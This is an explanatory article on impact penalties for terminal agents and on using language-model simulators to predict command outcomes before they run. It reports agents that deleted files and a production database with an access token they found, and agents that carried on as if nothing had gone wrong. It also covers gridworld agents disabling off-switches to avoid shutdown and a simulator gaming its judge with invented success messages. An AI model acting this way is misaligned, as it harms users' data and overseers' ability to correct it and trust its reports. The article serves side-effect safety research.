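# Using language models to simulate tool outcomes and estimate an agent's impact before it acts

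## Why does an impact penalty need a prediction of what a command will do?

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task, carries out the actions the model writes, and returns the results as text so that the model can choose its next action. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that type commands into a terminal. These commands edit files, install software, start services and run tests, and any changes they make remain when the next command runs.

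An impact penalty is one proposal for keeping an agent from doing damage that nobody asked for. It lowers an action's score more the more that action would change what is possible afterwards. Researchers developed two well-known versions between 2018 and 2020, in small game worlds. To calculate the penalty, the agent has to compare the future with a command to the future without it. It needs that comparison before it runs anything, which is a problem on a real computer but mostly wasn't in those game worlds. One way to make the comparison is to use a simulator, a language model that predicts what a command would do without running it.

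### Side effects

A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, because its designers did not think to penalize that specific action.

Many software developers use a program called Git to keep old versions of their files. Its `git clean` command deletes the files in a project folder that Git is not keeping versions of. By default it skips files on the project's ignore list, but with the option `-x` it deletes those too. Suppose someone asks an agent to clear out old build files, and the ignore list covers both the build files and a folder of measurements that was too large to put under version control. The command `git clean -f -d -x` deletes the build files, as asked, but has the side effect of deleting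 the measurements. *Stashing and Cleaning*, a chapter of Git's handbook, warns that there is often no way to get such files back. It suggests `git stash --all` as a safer option, which removes everything from the folder but saves a copy. The agent therefore has two candidate actions (commands it is considering but has not run) that leave the folder equally tidy, but only `git clean` destroys the measurements.

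Requests like this one do go wrong. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of harm that computer-use agents cause when nobody is attacking them, attributes 100 of its cases (22.9%) to wording that asks for a "clean" or "tidy" result and triggers destructive deletion. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% concerned overwritten files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were permanent. People post about disasters rather than routine use, so these reports show what the harm looks like but not how often agents cause it. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

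### The parts of a penalty

Why not just forbid anything irreversible? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, answer with an omelette. An agent that must make one has to break eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase, and a flat ban rules out both. They use a price instead. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

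Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $r$ is the reward for the task. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state $s_{t+1}$ deviates from the baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of deviation. (Krakovna and colleagues write the weight as β.) With a sensible $\lambda$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds an agent saves by walking through the vase, but not the whole reward for the omelette.

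The choice of baseline can change what the agent does. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, every change in the world counts against the agent, including changes other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a toy environment where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline and either of the two penalties described below took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been irreversible. Another possible baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. This goes wrong when the agent's job is to rescue a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back to break.

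The *stepwise inaction baseline* avoids both problems. It compares the result of an action with the result of doing nothing at this step, starting from the agent's current state. Other people's changes happen in both branches and cancel out, and each action is penalized only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing good work later. An immediate comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent schedules a deletion for midnight, only one line in a timetable has changed a second later. The remedy is to run both branches past midnight, with the agent doing nothing further, before comparing them. The baseline can still fail when doing nothing is itself harmful. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty by comparison.

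### Relative reachability

The first way to measure deviation begins with how easily one state can turn into another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, a state one step away has reachability 0.99, a state a hundred steps away about 0.37, and a state that no sequence of actions leads to has 0. Relative reachability is then

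$$d_{RR}(x; b) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\, R(b; y) - R(x; y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the state that the agent's action led to, $b$ is the baseline state, and $y$ ranges over all $n$ possible states of the environment. For each $y$, the formula takes its reachability from $b$ and subtracts its reachability from $x$. The $\max$ replaces negative differences with zero, so only losses of reachability count, and the formula averages the results over all $n$ states.

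In the Git example, one possible state has the measurements in their folder. If the agent does nothing, it is still in that state, so reachability is 1. After `git stash --all`, one more command brings the files back, so reachability is 0.99 and the loss is 0.01. After `git clean -f -d -x`, no command brings them back, so the loss is 1, and the same goes for every other state that contains the measurements. The penalty sums these losses over states so that it keeps growing as the agent does more irreversible damage. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, reaches its maximum after one broken vase, so breaking ninety-nine more adds no penalty.

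### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which have nothing to do with the task and serve only to measure what the agent could still achieve. The penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i} \big|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \text{no-op})\big|$$

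and the agent's score for action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s, a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

$R$ is now the task reward, not reachability. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued goal $i$ as well as possible. The no-op is the action of doing nothing, so the formula already includes the stepwise inaction baseline. The formula needs a scale because reward has no natural unit. One common choice is $\sum_i Q_i(s, \text{no-op})$, the sum of what the agent could attain on each auxiliary goal if it did nothing at this step. With that choice, an action that removes all ability to pursue the auxiliary goals gets a penalty of exactly $\lambda$.

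Here is the Git example again, with invented values for three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | `git clean -f -d -x` | `git stash --all` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Redraw a chart from the measurements | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Rename a function | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For `git clean`, the differences add up to 0.85. Dividing by the scale, 2.60, gives 0.33, and multiplying by $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in *Conservative Agency*, gives a deduction of 0.22. For `git stash`, the differences add up to 0.04 and the deduction is 0.01. If each command earns a task reward of 1, the agent scores 0.78 for deleting and 0.99 for stashing, so it stashes. This method doesn't require a rule about measurements, but someone or something has to supply the nine numbers in the table.

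AUP penalizes gains in an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains with shutdown in mind. If doing nothing would lead to a person switching the agent off, then avoiding the switch raises the agent's ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage that. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for decreases disabled the off-switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. The drawback of penalizing gains is that the agent is also penalized for improvements people would welcome.

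AUP is essentially the same as relative reachability when it has one auxiliary goal per state, "be in this state", and counts only decreases.

### How agents got the values in games

Both penalties were developed in gridworlds, which are boards of a few dozen states where an agent moves one square at a time and can learn what is reachable by exploring. Krakovna and colleagues ran their agent for 10,000 episodes, filling in a table of which states lead to which, and used a perfect model of the environment to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agents in *Conservative Agency* explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed their best guess for another 2,000. They learned values for 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, though as few as five were enough.

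*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It used a variant of the formula that divides by the number of auxiliary goals instead of the scale, and one auxiliary goal was enough. On the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty and earned 111% of its reward. But it had spent 100,000 steps acting at random and another million learning the values for that single goal, and Turner and colleagues note that an agent can still make serious mistakes while it trains. Such mistakes hardly matter in a game, because the next episode starts with everything back in place.

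### What changes on a real computer

Relative reachability is the first measure to become impractical, because it needs a list of states. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact version is not tractable beyond gridworlds, since it computes reachability between every pair of states. Ten files that may each be present or absent make 1,024 states and about a million pairs, even without counting edits to their contents. The workspaces that Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) consider in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* may hold millions of files, along with service configurations and system logs. If every command adds a line to a log, then strictly speaking the machine never returns to an earlier state, and everything the agent does is irreversible. A usable version therefore needs a rule for which differences between states matter.

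AUP uses a short list of goals instead, but it still needs a learned value $Q_i$ for each one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists this requirement among the method's main limitations. Its version for present-day agents replaces the learned values with scores from any set of evaluators.

An agent mostly can't learn those values by trial, because the commands that most need a penalty are too harmful to try. If it runs `git clean -f -d -x` to measure the command's impact, it gets the answer only after the files are gone. *R-WoM* (2025), a paper on simulators for agents that operate computers, also argues for predicting outcomes instead of exploring, because many actions are irreversible or hard to undo. An agent could run the command on a copy of the machine, but Li and colleagues point out that company workspaces are often too large, too costly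 or too restricted to duplicate. Zhong and colleagues built a partial solution, a filesystem that holds back every change until the user approves it, so an agent can run a deletion, inspect the result and reverse it. This works for changes to files, but it can't take back a password that has already been sent to another machine.

So both terms of the comparison have to be predicted. $Q_i(s,a)$ has to be predicted because the agent has not run the command. Doing nothing is safe to try, but $Q_i(s,\text{no-op})$ measures how well the agent could then redraw the chart if it tried, and testing that would mean dropping the task to draw charts.

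### State and observation

It matters whether a prediction covers the state or only the observation. The *state* is everything in the environment that can affect what happens later, whether or not the agent has seen it. The *observation* is the part that a tool returns to the agent, such as the text a command prints. *CUAWright* (2026), a design for agents that work through the terminal, defines the state as the condition of the applications and system together with all the stored files, and the observation as, by default, only the output of the last command. Simulators built on language models typically predict the observation, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does for terminals and several other kinds of environment.

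The formulas above use states, and an observation can reveal very little of a state. On Linux, the delete command `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, whether it has deleted one temporary file or ten thousand photographs. A simulator could therefore predict the output of `rm` perfectly and still provide no information for an impact penalty.

A command's effect also depends on hidden parts of the state. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment in September 2026. Some of the folders were junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but point to another location. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. The deletion also damaged the project's Git database, so the file history was lost.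 The agent had failed to recognize that the folders were junctions, and a simulator given only the agent's understanding of them would have had no basis for predicting the damage.

### Predicting the next state and judging what remains possible

Even if a simulator correctly predicted which files would be gone and which would remain, the penalty would still lack its main input, because $R$ and $Q_i$ describe what an agent could go on to do from that state. If the measurements are gone, for example, someone might still recover them from a backup or by repeating the experiment. Judging whether that is possible is a separate task from predicting the state, and a simulator may well be good at predicting the state but poor at judging what can be recovered.

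A command's immediate effect can be easy to predict even when it is hard to tell whether that effect can be undone, as an incident from April 2026 shows. An agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume holding the company's production database. The volume was on Railway, a cloud provider. Abdelwahab reproduces the command on Railway's blog. It is a single request to the provider's programming interface, naming the volume to delete. The command is called `volumeDelete`, so its immediate effect is easy to predict, but nothing in its wording shows whether the deletion can be undone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, a person who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their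 mind, while a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once and could not be undone. Railway eventually recovered the data. It has since extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface, so the same command ought to carry a smaller penalty now than it did in April.

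## How does a language model simulate a tool call?

A tool call is a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the values it needs, such as a file path or an email address. Normally, software outside the model carries out the call and returns a result. To simulate the call, developers skip that software and have a language model write the result. They did this first to test agents and later to train them. Unlike those uses, an impact penalty requires a full account of what has changed in the environment, so the exact content of the simulator's output matters.

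### ToolEmu

Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, short for Tool Emulator, in 2023. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) credit it with pioneering safety tests in which a language model stands in for the tools. ToolEmu has 144 test tasks and 311 tools, and GPT-4 originally simulated all the tools. They include tools for banking, smart locks, hospital records and traffic control. The simulator needs only each tool's specification, which describes what the tool does, what input it takes and what it returns, so nobody had to connect the tools to working systems.

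*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) describes how a run proceeds. The agent receives the tool specifications and an instruction. In one task, a user whose disk is almost full asks the agent to delete files and free as much space as possible. The agent chooses a tool and writes its input. The simulator, which ToolEmu calls the emulator, writes a result, and the agent reads it as if a real tool had returned it. The agent then chooses its next action. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished.

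Another language model, the evaluator, then reads the whole transcript and scores it from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The evaluator also has a list, written in advance and hidden from the agent, of what the instruction leaves out and what could go wrong. In the disk task, the user never says to keep important files, so the agent has to work that out. A safety score of 3 means the agent's calls had almost no chance of causing harm. A score of 0 means the agent made risky calls without asking, and severe harm probably followed.

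If a simulated disk held only junk, a careless agent could delete everything on it and still look safe. ToolEmu therefore also has an adversarial emulator. According to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025), this emulator uses each task's notes on gaps and risks to set up situations in which the agent is more likely to fail. *SafeAgent* (2025) has a similar pair of simulators. The standard one receives the instruction, the history so far and the current action, and the adversarial one also receives a description of the task's risks. If the agent runs `cat manuscript.txt`, which prints the contents of a file, there is no real file that the output has to match, but the adversarial simulator has to make up something sensitive, such as confidential data.

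Li, Fung and colleagues report that human raters accepted 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified as real-world risks. They call the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but it is the share of reported failures that the raters rejected, not the share of safe runs that the evaluator wrongly flagged. Despite these errors, the emulator saves testers a lot of time, taking about 15 minutes where a real sandbox (an isolated test system) takes about 8 hours. *AgentGuard* (2025) objects that language models wrote all of ToolEmu's tools and specifications, and that some of the tools do not exist.

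Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu to test agents, not to advise them while they act, so the 68.8% figure does not measure how accurately the emulator predicts outcomes. A test only has to find failures that could happen somewhere, but an agent about to delete files needs to know what will happen on the disk it is using. Plaut found that the safety and helpfulness scores hardly changed with the choice of emulator, provided it was reasonably capable, and so used a small model with 8 billion parameters throughout. That makes sense if the emulator's outputs only have to be plausible. The adversarial emulator would be even less suitable for advising an agent, because it is designed to make accidents more likely.

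Simulated tools then spread from testing to training, where an agent may need many thousands of practice runs. *CM2* (2026) groups ToolEmu with two later systems, Simia and the Generalist Tool Model. In Simia, a language model produces the environment's responses from tool definitions and the history so far. The Generalist Tool Model simulates more than 20,000 tools with only 1.5 billion parameters.

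### Qwen-AgentWorld

ToolEmu relies on a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt. The Qwen team at Alibaba instead trained a model specifically to simulate environments, and released it in June 2026 in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes how it works. The prompt has five parts, which for a terminal look like this:

- The task description tells the model to act as a terminal and predict the exact output of each command.
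- The action space lists what the agent can do, such as typing commands or pressing Ctrl-C.
- The initial state describes the machine before the agent does anything: its operating system, installed packages, free disk space and current folder.
- The demonstrations are a few example commands with their output.
- The simulation instruction sets special conditions. In the team's example, the disk has only 2 GB free, and the installation of a large package must download normally and then fail for lack of space.

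The initial state and the simulation instruction are optional. After the prompt comes the history of the session, and the model predicts the next observation:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c, o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $o_{\le t}$ is all observations so far, and $a_{\le t}$ is all actions so far, including the one to simulate. $f_\theta$ is the model with trained parameters $\theta$, and the hat on $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ marks a prediction. The formula has no term for the true state of the machine, so the model's only information about that state comes from the prompt and the output of earlier commands.

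This shortage of information shows up in the team's own experiments. The team trained an agent inside the simulator and then measured its success on Tool Decathlon, a test that covers 32 software applications. When the simulator had no detailed instructions on how the environment should respond, the agent's success rate fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. With those instructions, it rose to 36.1%. The team attributes the difference to the simulator having too little to base its responses on without the instructions.

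The same formula covers seven kinds of environment: terminals, software engineering, web search, Android phones, web browsers, desktop operating systems, and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking tools to language models. For phones, browsers and desktops, the model predicts a text description of the screen instead of an image.

Training had three stages and drew on more than 10 million recorded sessions between agents and environments. In the first stage, continual pre-training, the model learned to predict the environment's responses in these sessions. It also trained on specialist material in subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's software, for example, takes some medical knowledge. Many tools repeat the request in their replies, which teaches a model little, so the team did not train the model to predict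 most of the text in such replies.

The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, taught the model to reason before it predicts. The team used 7,094 examples, each the best of three attempts by a general-purpose reasoning model. One prediction from the finished model shows why reasoning helps. The command requests data from a local web server and passes the reply to a formatting program. The model reasons that the server never started because Node.js is not installed, so the request will fail without a message and the formatting program will receive nothing and stop with a particular error. Someone who looked only at the command would probably expect formatted data.

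The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes predictions, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. Most of the score came from another language model, which rated each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. Where the team had programs that could check an answer, these supplied a smaller part of the score, at a ratio of one to nine.

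At this stage the simulator began adding claims of success to its predicted output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making its predictions any better. The team countered this in three ways, which it describes as effective. Automatic checks gave part of the score based only on correctness, so praise could not affect that part. The judge's new instructions separated output that must match exactly from output that only has to be plausible, so praise did not raise the score where an exact match was required. The team also extracted the predicted output before judging, so that the judge never saw the model's reasoning, where the model could also have praised itself. This kind of error would be serious for an agent that is weighing a deletion, because an invented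 success message looks the same as a real prediction of success.

A less obvious problem is that the judge checks some details only for plausibility, including files that were on the machine before the agent started. The rule is fair, since no simulator can guess the contents of files it has no information about, and it does no harm when the purpose is to give agents practice. But the measurements in the Git example were such files, so a simulator could fill that folder with invented ones and still score well. Although the larger version beat every general-purpose model on the team's own benchmark, its training therefore did little to reward accuracy about the files an impact penalty should protect.

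### Four forms of output

Simulators differ in what they write as well as in how their developers trained them. Suppose a project folder contains `src`, `build` and `measurements`, and an agent is considering `rm -r build measurements`, which deletes the last two. A correct prediction could take four forms:

| Form of output | Correct prediction for this command |
|---|---|
| Text the tool would return | Nothing at all |
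| Full new state | The project folder contains `src`, with the following files … |
| List of changes | `build` and `measurements` are gone, with everything in them |
| Executable code | A program that stores the folder's contents and removes both entries when it receives the command |

The first form is the one Qwen-AgentWorld predicts for terminals, and it is not enough for a penalty, since a successful `rm` normally prints nothing, whatever it deletes. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes out the probabilities that a simulator of observations has to learn. In slightly simplified form, they are

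$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{s_t,\, s_{t+1}} p(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; p(s_t \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far. Read from right to left, the terms on the right give the probability that the machine is now in state $s_t$, the probability that the action turns this into state $s_{t+1}$, and the probability that the tool then returns the observation $o_{t+1}$. The sum runs over all the states and leaves only a probability for each possible output. For `rm -r build` and `rm -r measurements` alike, that is a probability of 1 for empty output, assuming the command succeeds. Reachability and attainable utility depend on $s_{t+1}$, which the sum has removed, so a penalty calculated from the returned text alone would have to be the same for both commands.

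The agent can partly get around this by asking a second question. After the simulated `rm`, it can have the simulator predict the output of `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, and a good simulator will leave `measurements` out. Training encourages this kind of consistency, because the judge for terminal sessions checks whether changes to files carry over from one command to the next. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a session in which the model saw the contents of a small file and several commands later predicted its size, 53 bytes, by counting the characters one at a time. But this works only for things that the prompt or earlier output has shown. If nobody listed the contents of `measurements` before the simulated deletion, the simulator can only guess what was lost. The agent also has to think of the right question, and `ls` won't reveal whether a backup exists.

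Predicting the full new state avoids guesswork if the state is small. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) used text games with about ten objects each. In one example, a player turns on a tap over a sink with a cup in it. The full prediction describes every object, including an unrelated stove, while a list of changes includes only that the tap is on and the cup is full.

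In one test, GPT-4 received the complete current state and predicted the next one, either in full or as a list of changes. With game rules written by a person, the full state was more often right when something had changed (59.9% against 51.6%), but the list was more often right when nothing had (73.9% against 63.5%). When a language model wrote the rules, the two forms did about equally well on real changes, so the wording of the rules may partly explain the first gap. GPT-4 is also several generations old now. On a machine with millions of files, a model can't write out the full state after each command, so a list of changes is the practical choice. However, if the simulator overlooks a change, the list looks the same as if nothing had happened.

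Simulators for web agents often use lists of changes. *Web Agents with World Models* has the model describe the important differences between one page and the next in plain language, because web pages are long and most of their content stays the same. *DynaWeb* (2026) also predicts a description of the changes, then applies it to the current page to produce the next one. Both methods describe only changes that the agent can see. If a page shows "Deleted" whether or not the site keeps a copy for 30 days, even a perfect list of changes to that page omits whether a copy exists, which is the fact that matters most for a penalty.

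A simulator can also keep a record of the state alongside the text it returns. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps this record as a short written summary. If the summary lists three apples in a shopping cart and the simulated tool reports removing one, a language model changes the three to a two. Unlike ToolEmu, Gecko uses simulation to help an agent before it acts. The agent tries a plan on simulated tools, revises it if the attempt fails, and only then uses the real ones.

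Zhang and colleagues had no correct summary to compare Gecko's with, so they tested the simulation indirectly by having a judge model distinguish successful solutions from failed ones. The judge recognized 96.7% of the successes with results from real tools and 91.3% with simulated results, and it identified 87.5% of the failures in both cases. This is accurate enough to be useful for planning. But Gecko's summary tracks the effects that matter for the task, so it can easily leave out side effects. If the task is to free up disk space, the summary might record that 40 GB was freed but omit that measurements were deleted. To support a penalty for side effects, the simulator would need instructions to record everything that changed.

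Executable code, the last of the four forms, keeps the state in a program's memory. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for safety tests, each call to a simulated tool updates a stored state and returns a separate observation, without touching any real service. Comparing the stored state before and after a call reveals a silent deletion. It is also easy to copy the state, run the command on one copy, leave the other alone and compare the two, as the stepwise inaction baseline requires.

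It is difficult to get the program right and fill it with the right data. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares code simulating 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded interactions with the real tools, half successful and half failed. Simulated tools based only on the documentation tended to return generic error messages. Those that also drew on records of the real tools' behavior scored roughly three times as high on two measures of how closely their wording matched the real responses. Before each comparison, though, the researchers inferred the real tool's state from the recording and loaded it into the simulated one. This was the right way to test the code, but an agent about to act on a live system has no such recording, so it would have to read the relevant state from the system first. The Qwen team also argues that code is impractical for simulating some environments, such as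 search engines, and that a language model can cover these cases, though its answers are less predictable.

### Training prediction into the agent

In all these systems, the agent can hand its candidate action to a separate simulator. Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025), in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, instead trained a single model to choose actions and simulate their outcomes, a method they call dynamics modelling, or DyMo. They did this because an agent can't learn which of several payments is correct by making all of them.

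Training began with examples that paired a user's request with the correct tool call, and others that paired a request and a call with the call's result. The second kind came from logs of earlier runs, including failed ones. Guo and colleagues point out that software has produced such logs for decades and hardly anyone uses them for this purpose. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the model wrote two calls for each request and predicted the result of each. The test environment then ran the calls, and training adjusted the model towards successful calls and accurate predictions at the same time.

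When the finished model receives a request, it writes several candidate calls, predicts the result of each and outputs the one it rates most likely to succeed. Only this call runs. The method relies on the model being better at judging calls than at writing them. After the first stage of training, its predictions of whether a call would succeed were right 93.6% of the time, while 72.8% of its own calls succeeded. Always predicting success would have been right a little over 70% of the time. After reinforcement learning, increasing the number of candidates from one to 64 raised the model's success rate from 84.3% to 88.4%.

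Guo and colleagues also let the model refuse a request when no candidate call reached a 92% predicted chance of success. With 64 candidates, it refused 13% of requests, and about 95% of the calls it made were correct. But it also rejected many calls that would have worked.

DyMo predicts much less than the state an impact penalty needs. It outputs a mark for success or error, followed by the message the tool would return. The tests also used single calls, so no call depended on the effects of an earlier one. A call counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's check, and a deletion that did what the user asked could pass even if it also destroyed other things. DyMo can predict that `rm -r measurements` will run without an error, but that doesn't show whether the deletion would do harm.

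The Qwen team later tried the same idea on longer tasks. They trained a model to predict observations, then used it as an agent without further training. One task was to set up a mailing list on a server where Postfix, the mail program, kept rejecting messages to the list. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would fix this, and it tried variations of that change until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that Postfix would reject the address before checking the route, so it added the address to the list of known recipients, and the task succeeded.

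The improvement came from better knowledge of how Postfix works, which a model can learn from other people's servers. To learn what is on a particular machine, such as which of its folders are really junctions, the model has to inspect that machine.

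## How can a penalty be computed from simulated outcomes?

A simulator predicts what a command would change. To turn that prediction into a penalty, an agent also needs a prediction for doing nothing, a list of auxiliary goals, and an estimate of how attainable each goal would be in either case. The estimates are the hard part, and an agent can get them in at least three ways.

Agents that plan with simulators already do part of this computation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators for agents, describes several web agents that propose a few actions, simulate the immediate consequence of each, and choose the one that scores best for progress on the task. Computing an impact penalty also requires simulating what happens if the agent does nothing, and scoring outcomes on goals unrelated to the task.

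### The procedure

1. The agent proposes $k$ candidate actions and gives each a task score.
2. The simulator predicts the state after each candidate, and the state if the agent does nothing.
3. The simulator writes all these predicted states in the same form.
4. For each of $m$ auxiliary goals, the agent estimates how attainable the goal is from each predicted state, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. For each candidate, the agent subtracts the estimates for doing nothing, ignores the signs of the differences, and averages them over the goals.
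6. It multiplies this average by $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the task score.
7. It runs the candidate with the highest final score, or does nothing if that scores highest.

As a formula, the final score of action $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a) = u(a) - \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\hat V_i(\hat s_a) - \hat V_i(\hat s_\varnothing)\right|$$

where $u(a)$ is the task score, $\hat s_a$ is the predicted state after the action, $\hat s_\varnothing$ is the predicted state after doing nothing, and $\hat V_i$ is the estimated attainability of goal $i$. This is AUP with estimates in place of learned values. The average stands in for AUP's scale, and the two give the same penalty whenever every goal would be fully attainable if the agent did nothing.

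The same procedure can compute a rough version of relative reachability. A developer lists a few conditions that matter, such as "`notes.txt` exists with its present contents", rather than every state, and treats reaching each one as a goal. A goal's attainability depends on how many steps it takes to reach, and the penalty counts only reductions in attainability.

An immediate comparison can miss delayed effects, such as the deletion scheduled for midnight, so the developer has to decide how far to simulate both branches. Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be. Their agent's only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which is worth 250 points if it stays on forever. It will be switched off permanently unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it disables the switch now, it can collect all 250 points. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on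 the next step and collect 249, so an immediate comparison gives a penalty of only 1.

Simulating past the shutdown requires a rollout, a chain of simulated steps in which each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. With the rollout, one branch is worth 250 and the other is worth 0. Turner and colleagues' planning agents used rollouts that ran to the ninth step, which makes them the closest precedent for the whole procedure. But those agents had perfect models of tiny game worlds and used auxiliary values that another agent had learned by trial and error.

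All the predicted states need to be written in the same form because the same state can be described in different ways. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) ran into this problem in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* when they measured how much agents in text games influenced what happened later. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position, but a method that counts distinct texts treats them as two states. When a language model had reworded the descriptions in a gridworld, the counting method's typical error was 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 bits for a method that learned to map equivalent descriptions close together.

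For a command-line agent, the simplest fix is a checklist of files, services and stored copies, with an entry for each one in every branch. The checklist also needs a way to mark items as unknown. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simulator called Trace2Env that keeps such a record and treats a missing entry as unknown. Without that rule, an unmentioned file would look the same as one that does not exist.

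### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an agent to clean up a software project. Besides the files under version control, the project folder contains three things:

- `.env`, a file of local settings such as passwords, which is on Git's ignore list.
- `notes.txt`, somebody's notes, which Git neither tracks nor ignores.
- A folder of dependencies, the downloaded libraries that the project needs. It is also on the ignore list.

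The agent considers three commands. `git clean -fdx` deletes all three items. `git clean -fd` spares ignored files, so it deletes only the notes. `git stash -u` also removes only the notes from the folder, but saves a copy in Git's storage. The three auxiliary goals are to run the project with the local settings, recover the notes, and build the project offline.

The values below are illustrative, and they assume that the simulator predicts every outcome correctly.

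| | Do nothing | `git clean -fdx` | `git clean -fd` | `git stash -u` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with the local settings | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recover the notes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Build offline | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean penalty | 0 | 0.967 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Task score | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Final score with $\lambda = 1$ | 0 | 0.033 | 0.467 | 0.65 |

The 0.1 allows for the chance that the libraries also exist somewhere else on the disk. On task score alone, the agent would choose `git clean -fdx`, because it leaves the tidiest folder. With the penalty, the agent stashes the notes instead and loses nothing anyone might want back.

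The agent's choice depends on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.32, the agent still runs `git clean -fdx`. Between 0.32 and 0.45, it runs `git clean -fd`, which saves the settings and the libraries but destroys the notes. Above 0.45, it chooses the stash. Raising $\lambda$ further never makes the agent do nothing, because the stash has no penalty. If no safe command were available, a high $\lambda$ would stop the agent from cleaning up at all.

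The list of goals matters at least as much. If no goal on the list involved the notes, `git clean -fd` would have a penalty of 0 and a final score of 0.8, and the agent would delete them. A handful of random goals was enough in gridworlds. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve others. For example, a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. Files on a computer can be much more independent of each other, so deleting `notes.txt` may affect only goals that mention the notes. A developer who relies on a few random goals could easily leave those out.

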